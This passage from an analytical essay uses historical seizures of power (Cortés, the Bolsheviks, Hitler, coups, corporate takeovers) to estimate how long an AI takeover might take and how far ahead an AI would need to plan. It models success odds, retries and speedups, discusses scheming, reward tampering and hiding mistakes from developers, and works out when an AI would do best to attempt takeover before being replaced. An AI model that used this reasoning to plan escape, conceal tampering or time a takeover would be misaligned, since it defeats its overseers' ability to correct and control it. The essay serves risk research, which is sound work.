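Looking only at successful seizures can also make a move seem more decisive than it was. The Turkish plotters of 2016 broadcast a claim of victory and still lost, but in a list of successful coups, such a broadcast would seem to have settled the outcome. Capoccia and Kelemen therefore recommend including near misses, as Capoccia did when he compared European democracies that collapsed between the world wars with others that survived.

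To judge whether a failure would have ended an attempt, we have to imagine events that never happened. The usual safeguard is to change as little of the record as possible, for example by considering only options that people at the time discussed and narrowly rejected. It is reasonable to imagine the Catholic Centre Party voting against the Enabling Act, because some of its deputies argued for doing so. Imagining that smallpox reached Mexico a century later changes much more of the record, because almost every ship from the Caribbean would have had to stay away.

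In *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, García-Montoya and Mahoney apply a stricter standard, calling an event critical only if it was both unexpected and causally important. An event is more necessary the more history would have to change for the same outcome to happen without it. It is more sufficient the more the surrounding conditions could have changed without preventing the outcome. They propose that a critical event should score well above 50 per cent on either necessity or sufficiency, and clearly above zero on both.

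Tlaxcala's alliance with Cortés would count as nearly necessary, since it is hard to imagine him taking Tenochtitlan without it. It was far from sufficient, because he had it when he lost the city in June 1520. The percentages are shares of possible worlds, which nobody can count, so using them makes a historian's judgement explicit but no more accurate.

García-Montoya and Mahoney also describe a rival kind of explanation, in which many small, unremarkable causes contribute to the same outcome. The MRC won over the Petrograd garrison regiment by regiment, and probably no single regiment was essential. Counting the garrison as one move is therefore partly a convenience. A staged takeover made entirely of small gains might contain no decisive moves.

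### What did opponents and luck contribute?

The table includes only the seizers' moves, but many of these were reactions. Four of the nine moves in Cortés's high count responded to setbacks: grounding the ships, defeating Narváez, retreating to Tlaxcala and regaining his allies in July 1521. Narváez's men ended up reinforcing Cortés, and Kerensky's attack gave the Bolsheviks an occasion to fight.

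Peasants also weakened the Provisional Government without any prompting from the Bolsheviks. Serge describes spontaneous risings across Russia at the beginning of October, with landlords' houses burning in provinces such as Tula and Ryazan. The government suppressed them in the few places where it had enough troops.

Whether an accident was decisive depends on whether something similar would have happened soon anyway. In *The Uses of Counter-Factual History*, the sociologist Randall Collins (2004) compares historical causes to storms that strip a tree. Leaves that survive one storm will come down in another, so the amount of stormy weather matters more than any particular gust. He argues that if the Romans had won the battle of the Teutoburg Forest in AD 9, their overstretched empire would have lost elsewhere on the frontier.

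Collins also reports a count of 500 books about historical turning points. Wars and battles account for 32 per cent of them, and close elections or political decisions for 25 per cent. Economic change is not one of the categories. Lists of decisive moves drawn from narrative histories probably have the same bias towards dramatic days.

His argument suggests that the Reichstag fire was less important than the decree that followed it. If van der Lubbe acted alone, the fire was luck for the Nazis, but they could probably have found another pretext. Seven months earlier, Papen had used a street battle in Altona, near Hamburg, to justify removing Prussia's government. The timing of the fire still helped the Nazis, because it came six days before an election.

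In both the conquest of Mexico and Hitler's takeover, luck affected the date more clearly than the result, although a delay could have given opponents time to recover. Smallpox was already in the Caribbean and would probably have reached Mexico within a few years of regular contact. Hindenburg was 86, so Hitler could expect to outlive him. If Hindenburg had lived until 1936, Hitler would have had to keep him and the generals content for two more years.

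The Depression is harder to dismiss in this way, because nothing else in sight was likely to make the Nazis the largest party within four years.

Collins's argument is also limited when applied to one particular seizer. He estimates that a single event could divert the broad pattern of history for about 30 to 50 years, which may be brief for an empire but is longer than most political careers. If Cortés had died in 1520, another Spaniard might well have conquered Mexico by 1550, but Cortés's own attempt would have been over. Similarly, a failed takeover by one AI system might end that system's chances without removing the conditions that made an attempt possible.

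### What does each extra move cost?

If a seizure needs n moves, each with an independent probability p of success, the whole attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Moves | Chance of overall success at 80% a move | At 90% | At 95% | Success rate per move needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 81% | 90% | 71% |
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% | 87% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% | 93% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% | 97% |

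Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1984), a book about a federal programme in Oakland, California, made this arithmetic well known in the study of government. A programme that needs 70 independent approvals, each 99 per cent likely, has slightly less than an even chance of getting them all. Yet many programmes do work, so some part of the model must be wrong. Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* (1989) concludes that the result depends on the model's assumptions and that the probabilities for the individual steps have no empirical basis.

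Coups have the same problem, and it is worse because the number of moves is uncertain. If each move had an 80 per cent chance of success, the Bolsheviks' overall chance in October 1917 would be 64 per cent on the low count and 21 per cent on the high count. Their real chances cannot have depended on how historians would later divide up the month, so anyone who divides it more finely has to give each move a higher probability. If an 80 per cent move is split into three equally risky parts, each part needs a probability of about 93 per cent.

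Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the failure to make such adjustments the "multiple-stage fallacy". In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) quotes and answers his objections. One objection is that people tend to give every stage a middling probability, so a sceptic can make almost anything look impossible by listing more stages. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate in 2016. Six stages at even odds would give him a chance of under 2 per cent, but he won the nomination.

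Another objection is that the probability of each stage should assume that all the earlier ones have succeeded. Suppose a government is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that each of a plotter's moves has a 95 per cent chance of success against a weak government and a 50 per cent chance against a strong one. Treating five moves as independent, each with the average 72.5 per cent chance, gives a 20 per cent chance of overall success. The true chance is 40 per cent, because a plotter who faces a weak government faces it at every step. For example, if Trotsky was right that Kerensky did not have 500 good soldiers on 23 October, Kerensky still did not have them on the 25th.

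jefftk agrees that the probabilities should be conditional, and says he used conditional ones in the estimate that Yudkowsky criticised. He defends the method because it forces people to think through the steps, and because businesses use it successfully to predict how many visitors to a website will end up buying something. But a business can watch thousands of visitors at each step, whereas nobody has watched thousands of attempts to win over the Petrograd garrison. The method is still useful for coups as a way to find the weakest step, but its final percentage deserves little trust.

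Retries can make a seizure much more likely to succeed. A move with a 70 per cent chance of success has a 91 per cent chance if the seizer gets two independent tries, since both fail only 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). The chance that five such moves all succeed is 17 per cent with one try each and 62 per cent with two. But a failed first try may warn the target. If that cuts the second try's chance to 40 per cent, the combined chance for one move is 82 per cent.

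By definition, a move that the seizer can safely retry is not decisive, so retries reduce the number of decisive moves as well as improving the odds of success. Capturing Tenochtitlan would have been decisive in June 1520 if Cortés had died in the retreat, but Tlaxcala took him back and he got a second try. The failure of Hitler's Munich putsch in 1923 ended that attempt but did not stop him from making a different one. The putsch was decisive if the "attempt" means that night, but not if it means his whole career.

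Alternative routes help in a similar way. If a route needs five moves, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, it works 33 per cent of the time. With two such independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 55 per cent, and with three it is 70 per cent. Oracle could have got past PeopleSoft's poison pill through the directors, a shareholders' vote or a Delaware court. These routes were not fully independent, because all of them would have been useless if Oracle had lost the antitrust case.

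Early successes can also make later moves easier. Suppose the first of five moves has a 60 per cent chance of success, and the next four have chances of 80, 90, 95 and 98 per cent if all the moves before them have worked. All five then succeed 40 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent if every move were as hard as the first. Hitler's takeover was somewhat like this, since each stage removed people who could have resisted the next. But success can also make later moves harder by uniting the remaining opponents, as it did when Zhao, Wei and Chu combined to defeat Qin.

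The earlier figure of 3 per cent, for an AI with even odds at each of five steps, also assumes that the steps are independent, that the AI gets one try at each, and that it has no other route. Its odds would be much better if it could fail unnoticed and try again, but could be worse if its first failure alerted everyone.

### Does a long list of moves mean a long plan?

Someone seizing power can make many moves while planning only one or two ahead. Lenin (1923), in *Our Revolution*, describes the October Revolution this way, quoting a maxim he attributes to Napoleon: "First engage in a serious battle and then see what happens." He lists the peace treaty with Germany and the New Economic Policy, which brought back some private trade, among the developments that followed. He was arguing against Sukhanov and other socialists who said that Russia had not been ready for socialism, so it suited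 him to present improvisation as a virtue. But he changed his mind often in 1917, which supports his description.

Hindsight also makes a sequence look more orderly than it felt at the time. Trotsky wrote *From October to Brest-Litovsk* months after the rising, during breaks in the peace negotiations with Germany, and said it was hard to recall events "even in chronological sequence". He had no newspapers or documents, so the remark proves little about how well the Bolsheviks had planned. It does suggest that later historians supplied some of the order in a neat list of seven moves.

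A takeover that needs few decisive moves can still take a long time to prepare. The German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 depended heavily on one move, killing him, and had been preparing for about ten months.

The length of a plan depends more on how many moves the seizer must commit to before learning whether the earlier ones have worked. Cortés did not need to be planning a siege when he allied with the Totonacs, because the alliance gave him food, porters and information at once. The brigantines, however, were almost useless without a siege. Of the nine moves in the high count for Cortés, building them is the clearest case of a move that made sense only because of a later one.

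## How much of the time was human delay?

Cortés needed brigantines to besiege Tenochtitlan properly, and even a very clever shipbuilder needs time to build them. He spent much of the rest of his thirty-month campaign waiting for people to answer, agree or arrive. A faster agent could avoid some of that waiting, so the length of historical seizures of power may overstate how long an AI would need.

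The time in these seizures falls into six classes: travel and messages, recruitment and persuasion, waiting for an opportunity, waiting set by law, physical production, and contest with an opponent. These classes describe only how the time was spent. Whether another person or a machine could have saved that time is harder to say and depends on what that person or machine would have needed.

### Where did Cortés's thirty months go?

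The table sorts the periods of the conquest by what mainly delayed Cortés in each. The dates are fairly certain, but the sorting is an estimate because he was often doing several things at once.

| Class of delay | Main periods | Months | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel and messages | The voyage from Cuba; the marches inland | 3 | 10% |
| Recruitment and persuasion | Four months on the coast; talks with Tlaxcala after the peace; gathering allies in May 1521 | 6 | 20% |
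| Waiting for an opportunity | The winter in Tenochtitlan | 6 | 20% |
| Waiting set by law | None | 0 | 0% |
| Physical production | Building the brigantines and their canal | 7 | 23% |
| Contest with an opponent | Fighting Tlaxcala, Narváez and the Aztecs; recovering from the retreat; the siege | 8 | 27% |

The winter of 1519–20 is the hardest period to classify because it is unclear whether Cortés was already ruling through Moctezuma and consolidating his power, or was a guest waiting for something to change.

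Cortés also used part of the winter to have his shipwright, Martín López, build some small sailing ships on the lake, and he took Moctezuma hunting in them. Noticonquista (2020), a history project at Mexico's national university, calls these ships a rehearsal for the brigantines of the siege. The Aztecs later destroyed the small ships. According to the American Historical Association, Cortés then decided to build ships that porters could carry overland in pieces. So part of the seven months of production resulted from losing the earlier fight.

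### Why doesn't every delay count?

A delay makes a project longer only if later steps have to wait for it. Planners of large building projects call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path. If carpenters need five months to build a ship and ropemakers, working at the same time, need one month to make its rigging, doubling the number of ropemakers saves no time.

In December 1520, a thousand porters set out to carry the sails, anchors and ironwork of Cortés's old ships from the coast to Tlaxcala. The carpenters were still cutting timber for the new ships, so the transport probably didn't delay the launch at all.

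The canal at Texcoco is a less clear case, because it could have delayed the siege by several weeks or not at all, depending on when the digging began. The canal was nearly three kilometres long and took about fifty days to dig. Rodríguez Hernández (2020) puts the digging first among the tasks that began when the army reached Texcoco in January 1521, before porters brought the dismantled ships and workers assembled them. In that case, the diggers could have finished at about the time the timbers arrived in late February, without delaying the siege. In other accounts, the digging started only after the timbers arrived, so it would have lasted until the middle of April, less than two weeks before the launch.

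Speeding up one chain of steps also saves time only until another chain becomes the longest. While López's team built the ships, Cortés was attacking towns around the lake, and was still doing so in mid-April. If he needed to finish those campaigns before the siege, having the ships two months earlier would have saved him only about two weeks. The saving would have been larger if he fought some of them only because he was waiting for the ships, which he may have done, but it is hard to tell from the dates alone.

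### How much could a faster agent save?

Suppose a seizure took a time T along its critical path. A share s of that time consists of irreducible steps, and a faster agent can do everything else k times as fast. The new time is

T × (s + (1 − s) / k)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

For Mexico, T is 30 months. A reasonable guess is that nine of those months were irreducible: three of travel, two and a half of siege, and half of the seven months of shipbuilding. That makes s = 0.3. If everything else went ten times as fast (k = 10), the conquest would take 30 × (0.3 + 0.07), or about 11 months. It would take at least nine months however large k was.

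The guess about s matters a great deal, as the next table shows. All times are in months.

| What nobody could speed up | s | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel only | 0.1 | 16.5 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Travel, the siege and half the shipbuilding | 0.3 | 19.5 | 11.1 | 9.2 | 9 |
| All travel, shipbuilding and fighting | 0.6 | 24 | 19.2 | 18.1 | 18 |

Once an agent is about ten times as fast as a person, it gains more from having fewer slow steps than from thinking even faster. With s at 0.3, going from ten to a hundred times human speed saves less than two months. Staying at ten times human speed but finding a way round some of the irreducible steps, so that s falls to 0.1, saves more than five months.

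The value of s also depends on the available technology. The time needed to cross from Cuba to Mexico was irreducible in 1519, but the trip takes only a few hours by air today.

The formula applies only if the faster agent would go through the same steps. It might instead skip some or do several at once, which can cut the time below the formula's minimum. A better informed Cortés might never have settled in the middle of a city he could not hold, which would have spared him the retreat and the months of recovery. Or he might have started building the brigantines in his first autumn, while he was still looking for allies. But an agent that hurries may also make mistakes that add new steps.

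### The main delay differs from case to case

| Seizure | Time counted | Largest class of delay | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's coup, 1973 | 10 weeks | Recruitment and persuasion | Over 90% |
| Nazi consolidation, 1933–34 | 549 days | Waiting for an opportunity | 70% |
| Oracle's bid for PeopleSoft, 2003–04 | 18 months | Waiting set by law | 80% |
| Conquest of Mexico, 1519–21 | 30 months | Contest with an opponent | 27% |

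In Chile, getting the officers to agree took almost all of the ten weeks. Speed alone would not have removed this delay, even though it seems the easiest to remove. An agent that needed Pinochet's support could have sent him messages more quickly, but it would still have had to wait for him to decide. If it had not needed the generals, perhaps because copies of itself could do their work, it would have saved most of the time.

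From July 1933, Hitler was mostly waiting for Hindenburg to die. He also used the time to win over the generals, so the 70 per cent includes some persuasion. Better planning would not have shortened the wait for the 86-year-old president's death, and an open move against him in 1933 might have led the army to intervene.

PeopleSoft's board resisted Oracle for all 18 months, but antitrust law was the main source of delay for the first 15. If regulators had cleared the bid in a few weeks, the board's resistance would have determined how long the takeover took, and nobody knows how long it would have lasted.

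A legal wait is still human delay, since it mostly consists of officials reading documents and judges hearing arguments, but the bidder can't speed those people up. A machine that could write a perfect antitrust filing in a minute would still have to wait for the agency to read it. The main trouble with asking how much of a seizure was "human delay" is that the term covers both delay by the people seizing power and delay by the people whose consent, labour or obedience they needed. A faster agent would avoid the first kind, but would still face the second if it needed the same people.

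### Was some of the waiting useful?

The strongest reason to doubt the formula is that it treats all waiting as wasted time. During some delays, opponents weakened or came to accept the change, and a faster agent would lose that advantage.

In Mexico, for example, the formula at k = 10 puts the fall of Tenochtitlan in January 1520. The soldiers who later reinforced Cortés, and probably smallpox, did not arrive until Narváez landed that spring. If Cortés had moved ten times as fast, he would have attacked with fewer than 500 Spaniards, before disease had weakened the city and killed an emperor, and he might well have failed.

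If Cortés needed Narváez's men to win, the conquest would have taken at least 18 months, even with the ships ready. He defeated Narváez fifteen and a half months after leaving Cuba, and the siege took another two and a half. That is twice the nine-month minimum that the formula gives when s is 0.3.

Waiting helped elsewhere too, winning the Bolsheviks the garrison and Kamehameha the island of Kauai.

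Waiting can also do harm, which is easy to miss when looking only at people who won. The delay that brought Cortés reinforcements also led him to lose the capital, because Velázquez had sent those men to arrest him and the city revolted while he was away fighting them. In the winter of 1519, Cortés could not have known that waiting would help him on balance. Defenders can also gain from delay, as Circon's board did when U.S. Surgical dropped its bid.

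A faster agent could also choose to wait, so speed would not harm it if it knew which delays were useful. Even if Hitler had been able to do everything else in a week, he could still have waited as chancellor for Hindenburg to die. But then the useful waiting belongs in s, along with the travel and the shipbuilding, and speed saves less time than it first appears to. An agent in a hurry, for instance because it expects somebody to discover it, would have to give up some of the benefits of waiting.

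### Which steps would stay slow for a very capable AI?

People who write about advanced AI disagree about how large s would be, though few put it in those terms. Several of their arguments are about which steps would delay all the others.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists five things that limit what intelligence can speed up:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells grow at a fixed rate, hardware takes time to make, and people take time to reply.
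- Data may be lacking. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very intelligent agent could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Laws, habits and governments get in the way.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

He adds that scientists often have to run experiments in sequence because each builds on the last. A large project may therefore have a minimum length that no amount of extra intelligence can reduce. This is the same idea as the minimum in the formula.

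Amodei imagines AI systems working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, with millions of copies running at once. He rejects both the idea that they would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that they would add very little. He argues that a shortage of insight causes much of the delay that seems to come from slow physical processes. Biologists knew about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes, even though no experiment had to run for that long. He also thinks that many, perhaps most, discoveries of this kind don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

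He expects the limits to loosen over time, as AI finds ways around them. For example, AI might develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what researchers can now learn only from live animals. In the formula, s would start high and then fall. An AI that waited might therefore be able to carry out its plan faster once it started.

Amodei was writing about benefits such as curing diseases, so his list needs some adjustment to apply to a takeover. He says an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get things done. An AI trying to seize power might be willing to do both, which would weaken the limit set by laws but not remove it. Oracle, for example, could not have ignored the antitrust case, because it needed the courts to recognise that it owned PeopleSoft. Amodei uses the same definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay about risks.

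The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects much faster progress. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that a new, more brain-like kind of AI will go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing humans within two years, and possibly almost at once. He argues that anyone who expects slower progress has to name a bottleneck that is itself slow to remove, and can't dismiss each ingredient of progress in turn by saying that something else will set the pace.

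Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, named one in the discussion below the post. Early versions of the new AI might need a thousand times as much computing power as the human brain to do the same work. Improving them would take time, and meanwhile progress would depend partly on how fast people could supply more chips. That dispute is about how quickly somebody could build such an AI, not how quickly it could then take over.

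In a second exchange below the post, which is closer to the question of takeover, one commenter thought that logistics matter a great deal. Developing technology that frees an AI from long supply chains, if it is possible at all, would take at least a year of experiments in the physical world. The commenter thought AI's quick mastery of board games was misleading, because a program can play millions of games and lose nothing when it fails, while most real experiments are slow and their failures have consequences.

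Byrnes replied that an AI would not need exotic technology. He thought it could acquire money, computers and human helpers in days or weeks. The commenter objected that its machines would still depend on human industry, and might stop working within weeks or months if that industry collapsed. Byrnes then described an AI running on a single chip, with its own solar panel and two remote-controlled robots that could scavenge more parts. He pointed out that solar panels last about 30 years and chips can last for decades. The commenter had been assuming that the AI relied on the electricity grid, and conceded that an AI with its own power could rebuild, though slowly and painfully.

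Byrnes and the commenter were partly arguing about different steps. Byrnes accepted that it would be a long time before such an AI could make its own advanced chips, but in his scenario the humans are already gone and "it has all the time in the world". Slow chip production therefore doesn't delay the takeover. The commenter mostly had in mind an AI that has to keep human industry going until it has built a replacement, so production comes before the takeover and may set its pace. Neither had evidence that could settle which order is more likely.

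A different commenter took the second view but drew a gloomier conclusion. Without near-magical technology, a hostile AI would need robot mines and factories, so it would need human help until it had automated the economy. But people would probably give that help willingly in return for wealth, leisure and better medicine. On this account, the AI might get people's consent quickly, though it would still have to wait for them to build things.

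Byrnes also asked why an AI could not do what Stalin did, since Stalin became a dictator without superhuman intelligence. The first commenter answered that Stalin was willing to wait a long time, already held a powerful post in the party, and did not have to build a civilisation from nothing. Most of the seizures timed here also relied on things that already existed. Hitler took over a working state, Chile's officers already had an army, and Oracle bought an existing company. Cortés had to build more than any of them, but he needed only thirteen small ships and a canal. These cases are therefore good evidence of how long persuasion can take, but they provide little evidence of how long an AI would need to replace the industry it runs on.

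## What plan length do these cases suggest for an AI?

The seizures timed so far took from a few weeks to several decades, but their leaders rarely planned more than a few months ahead. An AI might therefore need a much shorter plan than the length of a takeover suggests.

The last column of the table gives the longest known lead time, the time between starting to arrange a step and being able to use it. For coups this figure is an upper limit, because nobody can have planned a coup for longer than its preparation took.

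| Class of case | Preparation | Execution | Consolidation | Longest known lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palace coups (2) | 3–6 months | 24–30 hours | Not measured | At most 6 months |
| Other coups (9) | 2 weeks to a year, where known | 5 hours to 3½ days | Not measured | At most a year |
| Bolshevik seizure | 2–6 weeks | 2–4 days | 3–5 years | 3 months |
| Nazi consolidation | 6–10 months, or 8 years from the party's refounding | 23–53 days | 16 months | 4 months |
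| Conquest of the Aztec Empire | 4 months | 22 months | 4–26 years | 7 months |
| Hostile corporate takeovers (7) | 10 weeks to 4 months, where known | 1–22 months | Little or none | 2 years |
| Founding conquerors (5) | Up to 17 years | 9–28 years | 3–25 years | 5 years, or 17 for Qin's order of attack |

The two years for corporate takeovers come from staggered boards, where the target's own rules tell the bidder roughly when both elections will be.

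Lead times vary much less than execution times. The slowest execution in the table took about 50,000 times as long as the fastest, while the longest lead time is about 70 times the shortest, or only eight times if the founding conquerors are excluded. The recorded lead times are probably too low, since plotters leave few records and may have had longer plans that nobody wrote down. Long plans sometimes work. Afonso de Albuquerque, who isn't in the table, took seven years to carry out most of his plan to seize the ports of the Indian Ocean.

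### How far into the future would an AI have to care?

In his 2024 framework, Carlsmith lists a long enough goal horizon as one of the conditions for an AI to seek takeover. He gives the example of an AI that has to fetch coffee within five minutes. Taking over the world won't help it if that takes longer. Carlsmith expects many takeover plans to need a fair amount of patience, but gives no figure.

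He also thinks the case for expecting such patience is less clear than the rest of the argument. Companies will want AI systems that can, for example, make money over the next year, which suggests goals that reach about a year ahead, not the concern for the whole future of the universe that the classic arguments often assume. Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, still lists long-term motivations as a prerequisite, along with the ability to plan strategically and incentives that make seeking power the rational choice.

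*Scheming AIs* illustrates this with two hypothetical AIs. The first cares only about its reward for the current training episode, which lasts less than six months, and no AI takeover will be feasible for at least six months. It therefore has no reason to support a takeover, and might even tell its developers about other AIs' plans if that earned it more reward. The second wants gold coins over the next six months but won't be able to escape for at least a year, so Carlsmith concludes that it is "not patient enough" to scheme.

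An episode here is the period over which training pushes an AI to care about consequences. *Two concepts of an episode*, an extract from the same work, gives the example of training that runs from 1 January to 1 July. The longest possible episode is then six months, because nothing that happened after 1 July could have affected the training.

In both of Carlsmith's examples, the obstacle is the wait before a takeover becomes feasible, and the takeover itself would add to that time. Suppose the wait is 12 months, the takeover takes two, and the AI needs one month in control to get what it wants. An AI that exists today would have to care about what happens over the next 15 months, but one that a company switches on a year from now would have to care about only its first three months.

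A Bolshevik who cared only about the next three weeks would have had little reason to organise soldiers in the spring of 1917, but good reason to join the rising after the vote for it on 10 October. A short goal horizon is therefore a much better safeguard while an opportunity is developing than once it has arrived.

Consolidation matters only to an agent that needs lasting control. Carlsmith contrasts an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible across all time with one that wants three to five paperclips by 5 p.m. today. If the second AI seized power to get them, losing that power after 5 p.m. would not affect its goal. The October 1917 takeover took several years with consolidation included, but only a few weeks without it. Lenin had to consolidate, because his opponents would probably have shot him otherwise.

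### Can long-term goals appear by accident?

Short-term goals can only work as a safeguard if developers can make sure an AI has them. Training on short episodes may not be enough. For example, an AI might come to care about the number that records its reward in a database, and so want to stop anyone from ever editing it. Carlsmith points out that this would give it a reason to seek power over an arbitrarily long period, however short the episode was.

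Barak and Edelman are more optimistic. They think companies can get most of the benefit of AI from systems trained on short tasks, and that such systems won't develop long-term goals by default. They imagine an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its own later work. It could write one faulty test, accept a low reward for it, and then collect high rewards on every later task. They think it wouldn't, because its training rewarded each task separately and never taught it to give up reward now for more later.

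Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that long-term goals could arise in at least two other ways. In one, an AI with short-term goals learns to hide evidence of its mistakes, for instance by tampering with logs or faking user reports, because its developers reward it for results that look good. The developers later discover what it did and train it on those examples. That can teach the AI to stop tampering, or to care about whether anyone will ever find out.

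Selection could have the same effect. Suppose 5 per cent of AI systems have long-term goals and the other 95 per cent take every short-term chance to tamper. The 95 per cent keep getting caught, so developers end up choosing the 5 per cent. Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40 per cent chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

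His other route is scheming, in which an AI picks up some arbitrary long-term goal during training and works out that behaving well will stop its developers from changing it. Almost any long-term goal would give it that reason to behave well, so training could easily settle on one. He estimated about a 25 per cent chance that scheming would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

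Edelman answered that tampering would hurt the companies using such systems, giving them good reason to deal with the cause. He also argued that scheming would have to be extremely consistent to defeat his and Barak's argument, since otherwise developers could use the systems that don't scheme. That would help a good deal, but only if developers can tell which systems scheme.

We can't tell from history how likely Christiano's routes are, because people already have long-term goals before they begin to plot. But history does support his claim that an AI with a long-term goal could be dangerous even if it were worse than people at long-range reasoning. Lenin wanted a revolution for decades but was bad at predicting one, which suggests that a long-term goal can go together with a short planning horizon.

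### Does poor foresight protect anyone?

In their main argument, which is about planning, Barak and Edelman imagine two companies, one where a human chief executive leads AI engineers and advisers, and one run entirely by AI. They expect the AI chief executive to have little or no advantage. They compare this to weather forecasting, where elaborate methods easily beat simple ones over a few days but lose that advantage in longer-range forecasts.

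They also cite cognitive tests from the Swedish army, in which future engineers, lawyers and doctors scored higher than future chief executives and politicians. They argue that if raw intelligence made people better at long-range decisions, the most intelligent people would hold the top jobs. Critics thought this evidence was weak because a good chief executive also needs other qualities, and selecting for those lowers the average score. One commenter mentioned another study of Swedish chief executives, which found somewhat higher scores at larger companies.

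The historical cases mostly support Barak and Edelman on the limits of foresight. Lenin's forecasts failed, Cortés did not know that Narváez was about to land, and Hitler could not have foreseen the Depression when he refounded his party. But all three won, so the difficulty of long-range planning did not protect their opponents, who couldn't see far ahead either.

An AI's poor foresight would protect people only if a takeover required a lot of foresight. In a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay, one reader pointed out that an AI with no advantage at long plans would choose short ones. Most coups take about a day to carry out, which is well inside the range where Barak and Edelman expect AI to do much better than people.

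Plotters need other people's help, and Barak and Edelman doubt that extra intelligence makes anyone much more persuasive. Their evidence is that clever people still struggle to get a dog to give up a bone, though another reader replied that people are better at this than other dogs are. Most of the preparation in the coups timed here was persuasion, so if Barak and Edelman are right, an AI would gain less from its speed than it might seem.

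They also argue that the fair comparison is between an AI with long-term goals and humans who have powerful short-term AI tools. Coups are a rough test of conflict between similarly equipped sides, because plotters and loyalists usually come from the same army. Just under half of the attempts in Powell and Thyne's list succeeded. Equal tools evidently don't make a government safe, but plotters tend to act when they think their chances are good, so this figure is weak evidence of how a coup launched at an arbitrary time would go.

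A series of short steps can also add up to what looks like a long plan. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but has no idea how. An AI suggests one step at a time and seeks only the immediate reward for each suggestion. If the person can recognise a good next step, the AI may lead them to the billion dollars without ever having a goal that far ahead.

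Carlsmith uses the example to show how people might get long-range work out of safer systems, but it also helps to explain Hitler's takeover. On the morning after the Reichstag fire, Hitler could see that an emergency decree would be useful without predicting the events of 1934. He needed a lasting goal and a good sense of which available step would bring it closer. An AI with both could pursue its goal for years while planning only weeks ahead. If its goals were also short-term, it would have no reason to choose steps that led towards a takeover unless those steps also served its short-term goals.

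### Could an AI afford to wait?

Some people expect a dangerous AI to plan much further ahead than any of these conquerors did. In the essay published by IAI, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who regards patience as a mark of intelligence, argues that an AI could spend decades making itself indispensable. People would come to rely on it for energy, finance, healthcare and important decisions, partly for convenience. By the time it acted openly, they would have lost most of their ability to resist.

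The objection is that an AI may not stay the same for that long, or even stay in use. Further training might change its goals, deliberately or by accident. Its developers might drop it because a competitor has something better, or because the company has new leadership. To an AI with a particular goal, having that goal replaced could be as bad as being deleted. So the first AI to attempt a takeover might be barely capable of it but unable to count on a better chance.

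*Scheming AIs* describes a version of this problem with three imagined models, trained a year apart, of which only the third will be able to escape. The first can behave perfectly in training, keep its goals intact and still gain nothing, because a different model gets the opportunity. It has a reason to help a later model escape only if it can influence its successors' goals, or if similar training gives them similar goals anyway. Nobunaga's conquests similarly passed to Hideyoshi, though Nobunaga had not been fighting for Hideyoshi's benefit.

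How long an AI should wait depends on how quickly its chance of success grows and how likely it is to be replaced or changed first. Suppose an attempt today would have a 5 per cent chance of success, rising by 2 percentage points a month, and that each month there is an 8 per cent chance that the developers replace the AI or change its goals. Its overall chance would be highest, at about 11 per cent, if it waited about ten months. An attempt would then have a 25 per cent chance of success, but the AI would have only a 43 per cent chance of lasting that long. If it waited two years, its overall chance would fall to 7 per cent.

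Halving the monthly risk to 4 per cent would more than double the best wait, to 22 months, and the overall chance of success would be 20 per cent. In general, an AI does best to wait as long as the monthly percentage growth in its chance of success exceeds its monthly risk of being replaced. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how low the risk would have to be in Yampolskiy's scenario. For even a 50 per cent chance of surviving 20 years unchanged, an AI would need a monthly risk below 0.3 per cent.

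The calculation also assumes that the AI does it correctly, but some systems might act much too early and others might wait too long. An AI that doubted its chances might give up on a takeover and try to bargain for some of what it wanted.

In the historical cases, the people who waited longest did not need to hide. Kamehameha waited 15 years for Kauai while he ruled the other large islands, and Hitler was already chancellor while he waited for Hindenburg to die. Secret plotters had less time, and some, like Catherine's allies, had to act early to avoid discovery. The main exception is the group of German officers who plotted against Hitler from 1938 to 1944 and failed.

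Yampolskiy's AI would be more like Hitler or Kamehameha than like the officers, since everybody would know about it and most people would be glad to have it. That removes much of the risk of discovery, but someone could still replace the AI in a routine upgrade. The nearest human equivalent to being replaced this way is an officer happening to be posted to a distant garrison. An AI that nobody can replace any more could plausibly wait for decades, but it has already completed the hardest part of a takeover.

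### Is 2,000 hours a lower limit?

Few people have tried to estimate directly how long an AI's task time horizon would have to be for it to cause a catastrophe. *How likely is dangerous AI in the short term?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is one attempt. It assumes that causing a catastrophe would take decades or even centuries of skilled human labour but, to be cautious, concludes that an AI would need a horizon of at least one working year, or 2,000 hours, on METR's measure.

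According to the post's section *How large of a breakthrough is necessary for dangerous AI?*, AI systems could manage about 2 hours when it appeared. That left about ten doublings to go. About seven remain from the 16 hours that METR reported in May 2026. They would take a little over two years if each doubling takes four months, and about four years if each takes seven months.

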